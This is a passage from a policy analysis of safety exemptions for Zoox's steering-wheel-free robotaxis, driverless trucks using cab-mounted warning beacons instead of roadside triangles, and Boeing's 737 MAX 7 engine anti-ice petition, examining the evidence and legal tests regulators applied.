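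Like the cap on the hypothetical shuttle service, the fleet cap limited the total harm while NHTSA gathered evidence, but it did nothing for the individual rider. The evidence NHTSA required was modest, however. Zoox had to file its report and data for a month, meet with the agency and "reasonably" consider its feedback. A month is long enough to discover a frequent problem, such as cars blocking traffic, but probably too short for 50 cars to reveal rarer dangers.

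The ban on fares has even less to do with safety, since free rides are as dangerous as paid ones and may attract more people. It does remove a commercial reason to expand quickly, and it keeps the service within the purpose of a demonstration. Zoox had argued that section 30114 does not expressly prohibit commercial activity, but it did not propose to collect fares.

The remote assistant is similar to the supervisor in the earlier shuttle example, but has less control. The assistant can give a car guidance or tell it to stop or pull over, while the software handles ordinary driving. NHTSA allowed remote driving only for recovery, repositioning and other short operations. The assistant also depends on a network connection, and Zoox had to include every loss of connection longer than 15 seconds in its monthly reports. A car at 45 mph covers almost 1,000 feet in that time, so an assistant is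 more useful for helping a stranded car than for avoiding a child who runs into the road.

Few of these conditions make up for the missing equipment. The horn and the provision for moving a car manually come closest, because they restore things a driver would otherwise do. Most of the others guard against bad driving by the software, which no federal performance standard covers yet. The same risk would exist if Zoox had put the software in a compliant car with a steering wheel and pedals, but Zoox would not have needed an exemption, and NHTSA could not have used one to impose these conditions.

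NHTSA could change, suspend or revoke its permission for violations or safety concerns. The permission was due to expire on August 4, 2026. Zoox would then have had to show that it had exported or destroyed the cars or would keep them off public roads.

### A condition the software could not follow

On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox car came upon an active fire scene hidden by smoke and not marked off with cones. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote assistant guided it as it reversed, and first responders then placed cones across two of the three lanes. Zoox identified no injuries.

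Zoox recalled the software on 105 cars after concluding that it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke in some situations, particularly at emergency scenes. The company had been using that software on public roads since April 23, under NHTSA conditions that barred the cars from operating in heavy smoke. For almost three months, Zoox relied on a weather limit that its cars might not have been able to follow. A company can use a map to keep its cars off certain roads, but it can enforce a limit on smoke only if the car or the person watching it recognizes the smoke in time.

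It is less clear whether Zoox violated the condition. NHTSA allows a car to deviate temporarily from the road and weather limits when necessary to react safely to a sudden and unexpected hazard. This exception covers reversing out of the scene, but not driving in because the software has not recognized the smoke. Zoox might reply that no operator can plan around smoke that drifts across a road without warning.

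The reporting condition worked better. Zoox notified NHTSA of the incident on June 25, within the five business days it was allowed. It had new software on every car in public use by July 15, which was 25 days after the incident, and no owner had to bring a car to a dealer. This is good evidence for Zoox's claim that controlling its fleet lets it fix problems quickly, although new software is much easier to install than a new airbag. The remote assistant helped less because, by Zoox's account, the assistant began guiding the car after the car had stopped inside the scene.

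Zoox also reported that this was its only event of this kind. That is reassuring for a fleet of about 100 cars, but less so for a larger one. One event in the 12 weeks the software was in use would correspond to about 48 events in the same period with 5,000 cars, the most Zoox may build under the second exemption. A single event is a very weak basis for an estimate, though, and the new software should lower the rate.

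Other companies' cars had also obstructed emergency crews. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) describes a July 8 letter in which NHTSA told driverless-car developers that it had found "a clear pattern" of such interference, including failures to respond to smoke, flares and traffic cones. Reuters' *Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis* (2026) presents the recall as following that letter. Zoox dates its decision to recall to July 7, the day before the letter, although it had been discussing the incident with NHTSA since late June.

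A bill that Representative Kevin Mullin introduced in Congress could keep driverless cars away from a fire even if their software didn't recognize the smoke. Under the bill as Fischer summarizes it, officials could issue a "geofence notice" ordering the cars to avoid an area for up to 72 hours, and operators would have two minutes to comply. A car could still reach the fire before officials issued a notice.

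### The petition for a paid service

Zoox applied for a general exemption on August 22, 2025, 18 days after receiving the special one. It asked to be exempt from parts of eight standards, which cover windshield defrosting (FMVSS 103), windshield wiping (104), lamps (108), rear visibility (111), brakes (135), interior impacts (201), glazing (205) and crash protection (208). In March 2026, NHTSA asked the public whether it should grant the petition and on what terms (*Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption*, 2026), and it received 120 comments.

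Supporters emphasized that the standards were out of date. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that requirements for steering wheels, pedals, mirrors and wipers reflect an assumption that a person is driving, not an objective definition of safety. This argument is persuasive for equipment that exists only to help a driver, but less so for the standards on interior impacts, glazing and crash protection, since passengers can be hurt in a crash whoever is driving.

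The Consumer Technology Association (2026) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, also urged approval. In its *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition*, the Chamber cited its own estimate that widespread use of autonomous passenger cars could prevent 12,000 deaths a year. But that benefit would come from the software, which companies can also install in compliant cars. Zoox itself had tested its driving system in converted Toyota Highlanders. The relevant comparison is between Zoox's car and a compliant car with the same software, and the Chamber's estimate does not show which is safer.

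MEMA (2026), an association of vehicle suppliers, supported the exemption provided the evidence showed equal or greater safety. It asked NHTSA to explain how it judges equivalence for unconventional vehicles and to use transparent, objective criteria.

The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO (2026), a federation of transport unions, wanted NHTSA to refuse the petition. It argued that Zoox had not defined clearly enough where and in what conditions the car could operate, that passengers might be trapped after a crash or system failure, and that hackers might interfere with the controls. It also objected to the precedent, because it expected many more petitions if this one succeeded. It quoted NHTSA's guidance that general exemptions are "not a device to excuse non-compliance" for the sake of a manufacturer's preferred design.

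The public could see only redacted versions of the application and of Zoox's answers to NHTSA, so some of the detail the unions found missing may have been in the confidential parts. On trapped passengers, the docket contained a rescue sheet and an emergency response guide that Zoox had supplied in January. The unions were right about further petitions, since NHTSA already had an application for a driverless delivery vehicle from a company called Robomart when it granted Zoox's exemption.

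NHTSA granted the petition, rejecting the unions' main request, but it met some of their fallback demands at least in part. The unions had asked that Zoox obtain approval before changing where and how the cars operate, and the exemption includes a system of authorizations for such changes. They had also asked for data on malfunctions and other incidents. According to Reuters, NHTSA added reporting requirements for problems such as crashes and cars stopping inappropriately on roads. The unions also wanted proper standards, and NHTSA announced work with the engineering body SAE on a national performance standard for automated vehicles.

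NHTSA responded to MEMA's question more generally by publishing its *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* and asking for comments. Part 555 is the regulation for general exemptions. An applicant that relies on overall safety must explain how its vehicle differs from a compliant one under each standard, and analyze in detail how the vehicle's overall safety is at least equal.

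### How far the finding of equal safety reaches

NHTSA (2026) granted exemptions from certain requirements in all eight standards. It found that compliance would prevent Zoox from selling "or otherwise commercially deploying" a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one. The statute mentions only selling, so the added wording matters for Zoox, which intends to keep all its cars.

The brake standard is the clearest example of a rule that requires equipment meant for a driver. Zoox told NHTSA that the car has no brake pedal because no human will ever drive it. In 2022, Zoox claimed that the car's braking and suspension systems shortened stopping distances. If so, the car may brake at least as well as a compliant one when the software applies the brakes. But it lacks the protection of a person in the car who can press a pedal when the software fails to brake. The remote assistant replaces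 some of that protection while the connection holds.

Much the same applies to the standards on wiping, defrosting and rear visibility. Zoox's software does not need a clear windshield because it relies on cameras, infrared sensors, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. These give overlapping views in every direction, which is more than a driver gets from three mirrors. But a wider field of view is not enough to show that the car is equally safe. The recall concerned software that might fail to detect heavy smoke even with all of these sensors, whereas a driver who can see smoke ahead usually recognizes it.

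Zoox could not defend a departure from the crash protection standard on the grounds that nobody is driving, but it separately argued that its airbag design protects every rider. The departure may also be small, concerning where a warning goes more than how well the car protects its passengers. NHTSA describes its planned changes to the standards on interior impacts and crash protection as concerning sun visors and warning labels, and Zoox's application included an airbag label.

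NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that Zoox's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle". But he said the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would "operate appropriately".

Judging a car separately from its driver makes some sense, since NHTSA's standards for ordinary cars do not test drivers. The separation is harder to defend for Zoox, which leaves out the brake pedal on the grounds that the software will brake when it should. If the software drives badly, passengers are worse off than they would be in a compliant car with the same software and a pedal. A finding that the Zoox car is as safe overall therefore depends on an assumption about how well the software drives.

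NHTSA may have counted the operating limits as part of the car's safety, or it may have added them as a precaution. The interim guidance allows both. NHTSA can set terms to ensure that an exemption is in the public interest or that its legal ground is met. Applicants can describe limits on speed and weather when they explain how a vehicle is equally safe without meeting a standard. So a manufacturer could argue that a car without wipers is as safe as a compliant one if it stays out of the rain.

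The evidence suggests that the limits on Zoox were mainly a precaution. When NHTSA asked for comments in March, it described possible terms as a way to protect the public interest and oversee the cars. In its summary of the grant, NHTSA states the finding of equal safety without qualification, then adds that the exemption is subject to conditions. Morrison's remarks also support this reading. But if NHTSA needs the limits because it is not yet sure how well the software drives, the finding of equal safety depends on the limits in practice.

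### Operational authorizations

NHTSA had rarely attached terms to general exemptions, and when it did, it fixed them for the life of the vehicle. It concluded that fixed terms were a poor fit for automated vehicles because their software changes. A service may begin at low speed in one district and later expand to an entirely different kind of driving. Fixed terms would either hold the service back or require NHTSA to judge at the outset how well future software will drive.

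NHTSA therefore divided the permission into two parts. The exemption contains a permanent condition that the cars remain under the agency's oversight. A separate operational authorization limits how they operate. NHTSA issues the first authorization together with the exemption, so the manufacturer can start at once. If the manufacturer later wants new locations, different terms or new capabilities, it asks for a modified authorization. NHTSA may also change the terms when safety problems arise.

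This also makes decisions faster, since NHTSA has to assess only what the vehicle can do now. NHTSA decided Zoox's petition in about 11 months, while Daimler waited more than five years for a decision on the lights on its buses.

The drawback is that NHTSA makes the finding of equal safety once, while the service can keep growing. Carrier Management (2026) gives the car's top speed as 75 mph, but Zoox could not exceed 45 mph in the demonstration. Driving on city streets at up to 45 mph provides little evidence of how safe the car is on highways. NHTSA can ask for more evidence before it authorizes faster driving. The law requires public comment on the petition, but the agency has promised only to publish each authorization when it issues it. People who live along a new route may first learn of the change when it takes effect.

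The yearly cap limits only how many cars Zoox may build under the exemption by July 31, 2028. The exemption's terms apply for the life of each car, so up to 5,000 could still be on the road long after that date. NHTSA can end the exemption earlier if it no longer serves the public interest or if Zoox obtained it with misleading information, and anyone may petition the agency to do so.

Zoox can probably use its existing cars as well. General exemptions normally cover only vehicles built after the exemption takes effect, but NHTSA issued a rule that same week allowing older vehicles to qualify. Zoox still needs state and local approval to charge for rides, and Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* gave August 10, 2026 as the earliest date for paid trips in Las Vegas.

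NHTSA has pointed out that later robotaxis may not need individual exemptions once it revises its standards. It has proposed changes to the standards on brakes and on windshield defrosting and wiping, and has announced plans to revise all the others in Zoox's petition except the one on glazing. A car without pedals could then comply, and NHTSA could not set limits on speed, weather or fleet size as conditions of an exemption. Morrison expects the first federal standards for automated driving systems by the end of the Trump administration. If the old requirements disappear before those standards exist, NHTSA would have to rely mainly on recalls and its other enforcement powers, which it generally uses after a problem has appeared on the road.

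## Driverless trucks without roadside warning triangles

When a truck breaks down on a US highway, its driver must get out and set up warning devices around it, usually reflective triangles. A driverless truck with no one aboard can't do this. In 2023 two developers of driverless trucks, Waymo and Aurora, asked to use flashing lights on the cab instead. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates interstate trucking, refused in December 2024 because they had not shown that the lights would be as safe. Less than ten months later it allowed the lights under a three-month waiver, and in October 2026 it granted a five-year exemption that other driverless-truck operators can also use.

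Waymo and Aurora asked for permission in advance and argued that their approach would be equally safe. They could have argued instead, as Zoox first did, that a rule written for drivers does not apply to a vehicle without one.

### The rule and the legal test

The driver must turn on the hazard lights and put out the warning devices within ten minutes. Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026) lists the positions: one about 10 feet from the truck on the side facing approaching traffic, one about 100 feet away in the same direction, and one about 100 feet beyond the truck. If a curve or hilltop within 500 feet hides the truck, the driver must place the device on that side 100 to 500 feet away. At 65 mph, a car covers 100 feet in about one second and 500 feet in about five, so the rule allows the most warning where other drivers would otherwise see the truck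 late.

Land Line's *Aurora says DOT has approved its warning device exemption* (2025) reports that Aurora began driverless runs between Dallas and Houston in April 2025, before it had a waiver. Reason's *The Trump Administration Waives Obscure Safety Rule Blocking Driverless Trucks* (2025) therefore slightly overstates the rule's effect in describing it as a de facto ban on driverless trucks. But a company saves little by removing the driver if it must keep people close enough to reach any stopped truck within ten minutes.

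Section 31315 of title 49 of the U.S. Code lets FMCSA grant an exemption if it "would likely achieve" at least the level of safety "that would be achieved absent such exemption". The applicant must analyze the effects on safety and describe specific countermeasures. FMCSA must invite public comment and publish its reasons, and it may renew an exemption every five years. FMCSA compared the beacons with the triangles and gave no credit for how well the trucks drove, whereas NHTSA judged Zoox's car as a whole.

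The word "likely" sets a standard lower than proof. The statute is less clear about whether the beacons must match triangles placed correctly or triangles as drivers actually use them, sometimes late or in the wrong place.

### The beacon studies

FMCSA's notice refusing the exemption, *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024), describes a study by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute that Waymo sponsored. On a closed test track, 48 people drove toward a stopped truck, half of them by day and half at night. The truck stood on the shoulder, in the lane ahead, or on the shoulder after a curve. The researchers checked whether the drivers noticed the truck, understood the warning and responded appropriately.

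The study concluded that participants preferred the beacons. However, among those who said which device better signaled a stopped truck, eight out of ten chose the triangles. In daylight after the curve, all 12 drivers who encountered triangles detected and recognized the truck, compared with 9 of the 12 who encountered a beacon.

FMCSA called the beacons' performance at the curve "significantly worse", but the sample was too small to be sure. If three of those 24 drivers would have missed the truck with either device, there was an 11% chance that all three would be in the beacon group. The companies had to show that the beacons were as good, so this uncertainty counted against them.

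Aurora's own study was larger and more realistic. The company parked a truck on the right shoulder of Interstate 45 in Texas, and the truck's sensors recorded the reactions of more than 7,000 passing vehicles, whose drivers did not know about the study. Aurora tested a straight section, a left curve, a right curve and a spot beyond a hilltop, each by day and at night. In each of these eight conditions, it ran the beacons for eight minutes and then put out triangles for another eight, for a total of about 64 minutes per device.

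Overall, motorists responded 2.75% more often to the beacons than to the triangles. But the triangles did better in five of the eight scenarios, including the straight road by day and at night. The differences were small, and FMCSA noted that some drivers may have reacted before they came within range of the sensors.

Neither study measured how drivers react to a stopped truck with no warning device. Many drivers will slow down or move over simply because they see a truck on the shoulder, so the beacon and the triangle would get similar results even if neither did any good. Aurora could have tested a truck with no device in about another hour on the same road.

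### Why FMCSA refused

The companies wanted the exemption to cover themselves and "similarly situated companies" across the country. They also wanted to choose where to mount the lights, and asked FMCSA to accept "any configuration of similar effectiveness". The exemption would have covered untested lights on trucks whose owners FMCSA could not identify. The agency feared that operators would assume their own versions qualified, and objected that it would have no adequate way to monitor them.

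FMCSA also found gaps in the conditions tested. The reports did not describe the weather or show whether drivers could see the beacons past a trailer taller than the cab. People had apparently switched on the beacons in both studies, so there was no evidence that an automated truck would do so in time.

Curves were the hardest problem for beacons. A beacon sits on the cab, so its light has to reach farther than the warning from a triangle behind the trailer. A bright light can make up the distance on a straight road, but it may not be visible around a blind curve, whereas a driver can carry a triangle back to where other people will see it. Waymo and Aurora replied that their studies had included curves, but one of Aurora's curves appeared to be on a road with a 75 mph limit and was probably gentle.

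Of the 51 public comments, 25 were in favor, 25 raised concerns and one was neutral. The companies answered them in two and a half pages, without new evidence. On electrical failure, for example, they wrote that operators "can and should" design the beacons to survive the loss of one power source, but did not show how.

FMCSA said the companies could apply again, and suggested that a new request define the beacons better and limit their use to named companies in particular places. Aurora went to court instead, arguing that the refusal held back innovation for no valid or lawful reason. On October 9, 2025, the day it received its waiver, Aurora announced in *An Update on Warning Beacons* that it would drop the case. The court therefore never ruled on whether FMCSA had applied the test correctly.

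### What changed by October 2025

FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) took effect on October 10 and lasted three months. The agency promised to reissue it unless Aurora broke the terms or a safety problem emerged. The last renewal, FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2026), ran until October 9, 2026.

The trucks had to operate mainly on interstate highways and could not carry passengers or hazardous materials, or pull double or triple trailers. FMCSA specified the beacons' color, brightness and minimum height, and required a backup power source. Operators had five days to report any crash that happened while the beacons were on or should have been. They also had to report on the beacons' reliability after each three-month term.

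| Problem FMCSA identified in 2024 | Waiver, October 2025 | Exemption, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vague description of the beacons | Detailed specification | Detailed specification |
| No adequate monitoring | Crash reports and a report each term | Crash reports and annual reports |
| Unknown operators | Open to others that certified compliance | Open to others that notify FMCSA and certify compliance |
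| No evidence that automated trucks would activate the lights | Activation required within 10 minutes | Activation required within 5 minutes, after a year of use |
| No test of a stopped truck without a device | No new study | Same two studies submitted |

New evidence cannot explain the waiver, because Aurora collected its data from driverless operation only after the waiver began. When it applied for a longer exemption in April 2026, it submitted the same two studies from 2022.

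The request was not much narrower either. Any company with Level 4 trucks, which drive themselves within defined conditions, could join the waiver by certifying under penalty of perjury that it would comply, and had to wait at most one business day. The waiver did not cap the number of trucks, while Zoox's first exemption was limited to 50 cars. But the waiver's restrictions on roads and cargo reduced exposure, and its three-month term gave FMCSA a regular opportunity to reconsider.

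The conditions addressed the complaints about vague beacons and missing oversight, but they did not fix the main weakness of the studies. FMCSA could also have written similar conditions in 2024, so the most likely reason it acted when it did is a change of policy. The refusal came in the last weeks of the Biden administration. In April 2025 the Department of Transportation, FMCSA's parent department, announced a framework for removing regulatory barriers to automated vehicles. *US Grants Safety Feature Exemption For Self-Driving Trucks* (Hayek, 2026) quotes Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy as saying that the country was in a race with China to innovate. FMCSA later defended the waiver in court partly by arguing that it would promote innovation.

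Promoting innovation may be a good reason for FMCSA to consider an application quickly, but it is not evidence that a beacon works as well as a triangle.

### Ten hours of use

During the first waiver, 34 of Aurora's trucks drove more than 500,000 miles, with their beacons on for almost 10 hours in total. According to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), Aurora reported no faults and no crashes involving a stopped truck. This is useful evidence that the trucks can turn on their own beacons and keep them lit.

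Ten hours of stopping without a crash is very weak evidence about the crash rate. It rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly one crash per three hours stopped. The true rate is surely far lower with either device, and Aurora would need vastly more data to detect a difference between them.

FMCSA nevertheless found in October 2026 that the beacons were likely to be at least as safe as warning triangles. The Trucker's *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (2026) reports that the agency relied on operating experience and additional safeguards. FMCSA also read the research more favorably than before. Infobae's *Estados Unidos autorizó a los camiones sin conductor* (2026) reports that the agency found motorists began to brake or change lanes farther from the truck when they saw beacons, and passed more slowly at night. If these findings come from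 the 2022 studies, FMCSA had drawn a very different conclusion from them two years earlier.

Infobae also reports that FMCSA admitted there is no evidence that triangles substantially improve other drivers' reaction times. This is probably the best argument for the exemption. If triangles achieve little, a beacon can easily match them, and the statute does not require it to do better. However, the lack of evidence does not show that triangles don't help, and neither beacon study was designed to test whether they do.

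### What the beacon has to replace

A warning triangle gives warning some distance from the truck, can be moved by the driver to suit the road, and needs no power. A company that replaces it has to show that the new device matches the triangle in each of these respects, or that its advantages outweigh its shortcomings. The company also has to test the device in the difficult places that the rule specifically addresses, because an average over mostly easy roads can hide a failure at a blind curve.

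The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truckers who own their vehicles, objected on all these points. Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026) reports OOIDA's argument that the studies did not cover the range of weather, roads, lighting and traffic that trucks meet. Michael Eaton, a commenter, added that triangles are meant to warn people from far enough away, as well as to be visible. OOIDA had also asked in 2023 what would happen if the lights failed. Transit workers raised the same concern about fires, electrical faults and trucks lying on their sides.

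FMCSA replied that triangles fail too. Wind or traffic can knock them over, and a driver may misplace them or be too badly hurt in a crash to put them out. The agency said it had "no data suggesting" that beacons fail more often in such cases. The criticism of triangles is fair, but a lack of data is a weak basis for finding beacons equally safe, because the applicant is supposed to provide the data. FMCSA had also changed its comparison since 2024, when it compared the beacon with an "appropriately placed" triangle.

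A fire, a rollover or an electrical fault may stop the truck and disable its beacons at the same moment, so the beacons are most likely to fail when other drivers need them. A simple count of failures would miss this disadvantage. Backup power deals with some electrical faults but does not help if the cab is burning or facing the ground. A triangle usually still works after any of these events, if the driver can place it.

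Aurora and its supporters had a stronger point about timing, since a driver may need several minutes to put out triangles, while a beacon can start flashing as soon as the truck stops. The exemption requires the beacons to be on as soon as possible and within five minutes, half the time a human driver gets.

The applicants also emphasized that nobody has to walk along a dark highway to place a beacon. FMCSA gave this no weight in 2024 because the application concerned trucks without drivers. That was arguably too strict. If Aurora had to keep a driver aboard because it lacked an exemption, that driver would face the danger of walking along the highway.

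Other critics objected to driverless trucking more broadly. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* (2026) reports that the Truck Safety Coalition called the exemption "regulatory malpractice" and complained that so little information was available about a revolutionary technology. The Teamsters union supported a Nevada bill to require a trained human operator in every commercial vehicle over 26,000 pounds. The bill passed the state senate but failed in the assembly. Better beacons would not satisfy the union, because it also wants to protect its members' jobs.

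Kostas Giannoulias, who hauls freight by van in Texas and Oklahoma, challenged the waivers in a federal appeals court in September 2026. FMCSA argued that the danger to him was too speculative to give him the right to sue. On October 5 the court refused to suspend the waiver while it considered the case, and Giannoulias asked it to reconsider the same day. If courts accept FMCSA's argument, few road users could bring such a challenge, because the risk to any one of them is tiny even when the total risk is not.

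### One operator or a whole industry

FMCSA wrote in 2024 that industry-wide exemptions are "not the norm". It had refused an industry-wide exemption for a device from Intellistop that makes a truck's brake lights pulse for two seconds before they burn steadily. In June 2024, it granted exemptions to two named carriers, Bozeman and Meiborg, after finding that each would likely be as safe with the device as without it. It required quarterly data on crashes and other incidents.

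The same device can therefore pass the test when one company applies for itself but fail when the application covers the whole industry. FMCSA can ask a known operator how many trucks it has, where they run and who maintains the lights, and can withdraw permission if something goes wrong. An industry-wide applicant has to show that the device will be safe when used by companies that may not exist yet, and its own good record is little evidence of how carefully they will install it.

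A precise specification solves part of this problem because FMCSA then knows what each company must install, but it does not ensure that every company's software will recognize a breakdown and turn on the lights. Kodiak, another developer of driverless trucks, operated under the waiver and plans to use the exemption, but the usage data in Aurora's application came only from Aurora's trucks.

Aurora had 109 trucks when it applied in April 2026, and it expects to have 30,000 driverless trucks on US highways by 2030. If those stop as often as the 34 trucks in the first waiver, their beacons will be on for about 35,000 hours a year. FMCSA will then have far better data, but only after many more motorists have passed the trucks.

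An exemption this broad is close to a new rule for driverless trucks. Transport unions argued in 2023 that Waymo and Aurora should have asked FMCSA to change the regulation. FMCSA has since suggested that it might consider beacons for ordinary trucks in a future rulemaking, but it has not changed the triangle requirement, so drivers of those trucks must still walk out onto the highway to set up the triangles.

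## Boeing 737 MAX 7: a pilot procedure in place of a design fix

The 737 MAX 7, the smallest model in Boeing's newest family of jets, had a fault in the system that keeps ice off the engines. In November 2023 Boeing asked to have pilots guard against the fault by hand until it had a redesign ready, roughly the reverse of Aurora's request to have a device do a driver's job. The FAA was already relying on the same procedure for MAX airplanes in service.

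Pilots, retired safety engineers and a senator objected to the request, and Boeing withdrew it in January 2024, before the FAA had ruled on it. In August 2026 the agency certified the MAX 7 with a redesigned system.

### The fault and the FAA's order

The anti-ice system sends hot air from the engine to the inlet, the rounded front end of the engine's housing. On older 737s, which have metal inlets, leaving the system on wastes some energy. The MAX's inlets are carbon composite, which heat can damage, as The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wants FAA to exempt Max 7 from safety rules* explains.

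The FAA learned of the problem in June 2023. Flight tests and analysis had shown that at certain combinations of altitude, temperature and engine speed, using the engine anti-ice system for more than five minutes in dry air can overheat the inlet's inner wall until it fails. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2023), the inlet could then break away. Debris could break a window and endanger the passengers beside it, or hit the wing or tail and cause a loss of control. The extra drag could also make the airplane run out of fuel on some flights.

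An airworthiness directive is a binding order to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft. The FAA issued this one without first inviting comment, and it took effect on August 25, 2023. Airlines had 15 days to add a limit to their flight manuals. The limit barred pilots from using the system "when not in actual or anticipated icing conditions", according to Broderick's *FAA Faces Tough Choice On Latest 737-7 Exemption Request* in Aviation Week. Pilots are not allowed five minutes of use outside those conditions, because damage can start at five minutes.

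The FAA also stopped allowing airlines to dispatch a MAX with an anti-ice valve locked open. The directive covered 402 US airplanes, at an estimated cost of $85 each for an hour's work. The FAA called it an interim action because Boeing was developing a modification.

### Boeing's petition

Boeing asked for a time-limited exemption until May 31, 2026. The FAA (2023) listed the rules concerned as sections 25.603(c), 25.609(a), 25.901(d), 25.1309(b) and (d) and 25.1535 of its regulations, and two paragraphs of an appendix on long flights far from an airport. (The reference to 25.901(d) may be a slip, since the dispute was about 25.901(c), which deals with single failures in engine installations.)

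Boeing pointed out that the MAX had flown more than 6.5 million hours since 2017 with no reported case of parts coming off because of an overheated inlet. It had also assessed the risk that "multiple, independent system failures" would cause a breakup and found it "extremely improbable". Boeing also argued that the MAX 7 would be no less safe than the MAX 8 and MAX 9, which were carrying passengers every day under the same procedure.

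Requests like this were routine. According to Broderick, both MAX models still awaiting approval already had several time-limited exemptions. The FAA's *Petition for Exemption; Summary of Petition Received; The Boeing Company* (2023) records that earlier in 2023 Boeing had asked for another on the MAX 7, until March 2027, for the electronics that control the wing flaps and slats.

The accident record was stronger evidence for Boeing than such records usually are. During almost all of those 6.5 million hours, pilots had no special instruction to switch the system off, and still no inlet was known to have broken up. But Boeing's figure includes every hour of flight, and the inlet was tested only during hours in dry air with the system on and the engine at a harmful setting.

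Even taken at face value, the record rules out only rates above about one breakup per 2.2 million flight hours, with 95% confidence. FAA guidance treats "extremely improbable" as roughly one per billion flight hours or rarer. Boeing's claim therefore depended almost entirely on its risk assessment and on which failures it had counted.

### One lapse or several failures

The MAX does not alert its crew when the anti-ice system needs to be switched off. Dennis Tajer, a spokesman for the Allied Pilots Association, which represents 15,000 American Airlines pilots, told The Spokesman-Review that pilots of other aircraft quite often leave anti-ice on by mistake. His union did not want exemptions "that depend on human memory".

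John Cox, a pilot and safety consultant, doubted that the procedure was practical. An airplane flying along the tops of clouds moves in and out of icing conditions, so the crew would have to keep switching the system on and off. A distracted crew could enter cloud with it off. Ice would then build up on the inlet, and the engine would suck it in when the pilots turned the heat back on. The procedure therefore guards against one hazard but makes another somewhat more likely, and the petition's supporters would have had to count both.

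The Foundation for Aviation Safety, a group set up by Ed Pierson, a former Boeing manager, challenged the risk assessment. Under Section 25.901(c), no single failure may endanger the airplane. The Foundation read this to mean that the manufacturer must assume the failure has happened and show that something else prevents the accident. It argued that a pilot forgetting a switch is a foreseeable single failure, so the probability of it happening was irrelevant.

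Boeing and its critics may each have been right about a different sequence of events. Several independent equipment failures on one flight could well be extremely improbable, but a crew can forget a switch without any equipment failing. Suppose crews leave the system on in dry air once in 1,000 flight hours. To keep breakups to one per billion flight hours, no more than one lapse in a million could end in a breakup. The rate could be that low, because the altitude, temperature and engine speed must also be wrong and a damaged inlet may hold together. But Boeing would have had to show this, and Joe Jacobsen, a retired FAA engineer who advises the Foundation, said the petition contained no such evidence.

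Mike Dostert, another retired FAA engineer and adviser to the group, added that a lapse by the crew could damage both engines at once. Engineers normally rely on two engines being unlikely to fail together, but that protection is lost if the crew forgets the procedure.

A warning light would have answered much of this criticism. Current rules on crew alerting might have led Boeing to fit a better warning system, but in 2022 Congress let it certify the MAX 7 and MAX 10 without meeting them, after Boeing's chief executive, Dave Calhoun, threatened to cancel the MAX 10. The Foundation argued that the 737's older alerting system made pilots more likely to miss the mistake. The earlier exemption had thus weakened the pilot procedure that Boeing offered in support of the next one.

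The FAA accepts pilot procedures when the crew can tell that something is wrong. In October 2026 it cleared a navigation software fault on the MAX 10, finding that the cockpit indications were clear and that pilots remained in control when the fault occurred (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue*). It certified the airplane about two weeks later (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). The anti-ice procedure, by contrast, required pilots to remember a problem they could not see, much as Daimler expected its bus drivers to find an unlit switch.

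### Exemptions and findings of equivalent safety

The FAA has two main ways to certify an aircraft that does not meet a design rule. One is to find, under section 21.21 of its regulations, that other factors make up for the unmet rule and give an "equivalent level of safety". A manufacturer might show, for example, that a pictogram marks an exit as clearly as the lettered sign the rule describes. Such a finding has no end date, and the FAA does not have to ask for public comment.

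The FAA must find that an exemption is in the public interest before granting it. The petitioner must explain either how the exemption would provide at least as much safety as the rule or why it would not reduce safety. The FAA publishes a summary of the petition and normally invites comments.

Boeing took the second of those options and claimed that there would be no adverse effect. A finding of equivalent safety has to hold for as long as the design does, so Boeing could hardly have asked for one while promising to replace the design. The Foundation also argued that the FAA would not be demanding a redesign if the procedure were as safe as compliance. This slightly overstated the FAA's position, since it had said only that it "might consider" a further order once the modification was available. But calling the procedure interim does imply that the FAA did not think it good enough to keep.

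Whether the MAX 7 would "adversely affect" safety depends on what it is compared with. Boeing compared it with the MAX 8 and MAX 9, which had the same fault. NHTSA rejected a similar comparison when Ford measured its airbag inflators against Nissan's. A passenger on a MAX 7 would have run about the same risk as one on a MAX 8, but both would have been at greater risk than on an airplane with a sound inlet. Each MAX 7 that entered service would also have added to the total risk.

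Section 21.21 also requires that no feature of an aircraft make it unsafe, which was a further difficulty for Boeing because the FAA had just called this feature an "unsafe condition". The FAA could have reasoned that the manual limit removed the danger, but it would then have had to explain why it wanted the limit to be temporary.

### Why the FAA could accept the procedure for airplanes in service

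Cox thought the only options for the MAX 8 and MAX 9 were to restrict the anti-ice system or ground the fleet. He did not think the fault justified grounding, and called the restriction "probably the best compromise". But he recommended refusing the MAX 7 petition because he was uncomfortable certifying an airplane with an acknowledged potential unsafe condition.

Boeing's record can justify letting an airplane fly and still be much too weak to certify a new design, which supports treating the two cases differently. Even if every breakup killed everyone aboard, the record would put the average individual risk below about one per 2.2 million flight hours. That is far below the FAA draft handbook's limit for carrying passengers, one per 100,000, but not low enough to ensure that the risk meets the handbook's ordinary guideline of one per 10 million. The target for a new design is one per billion,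 over 400 times stricter than the record can support.

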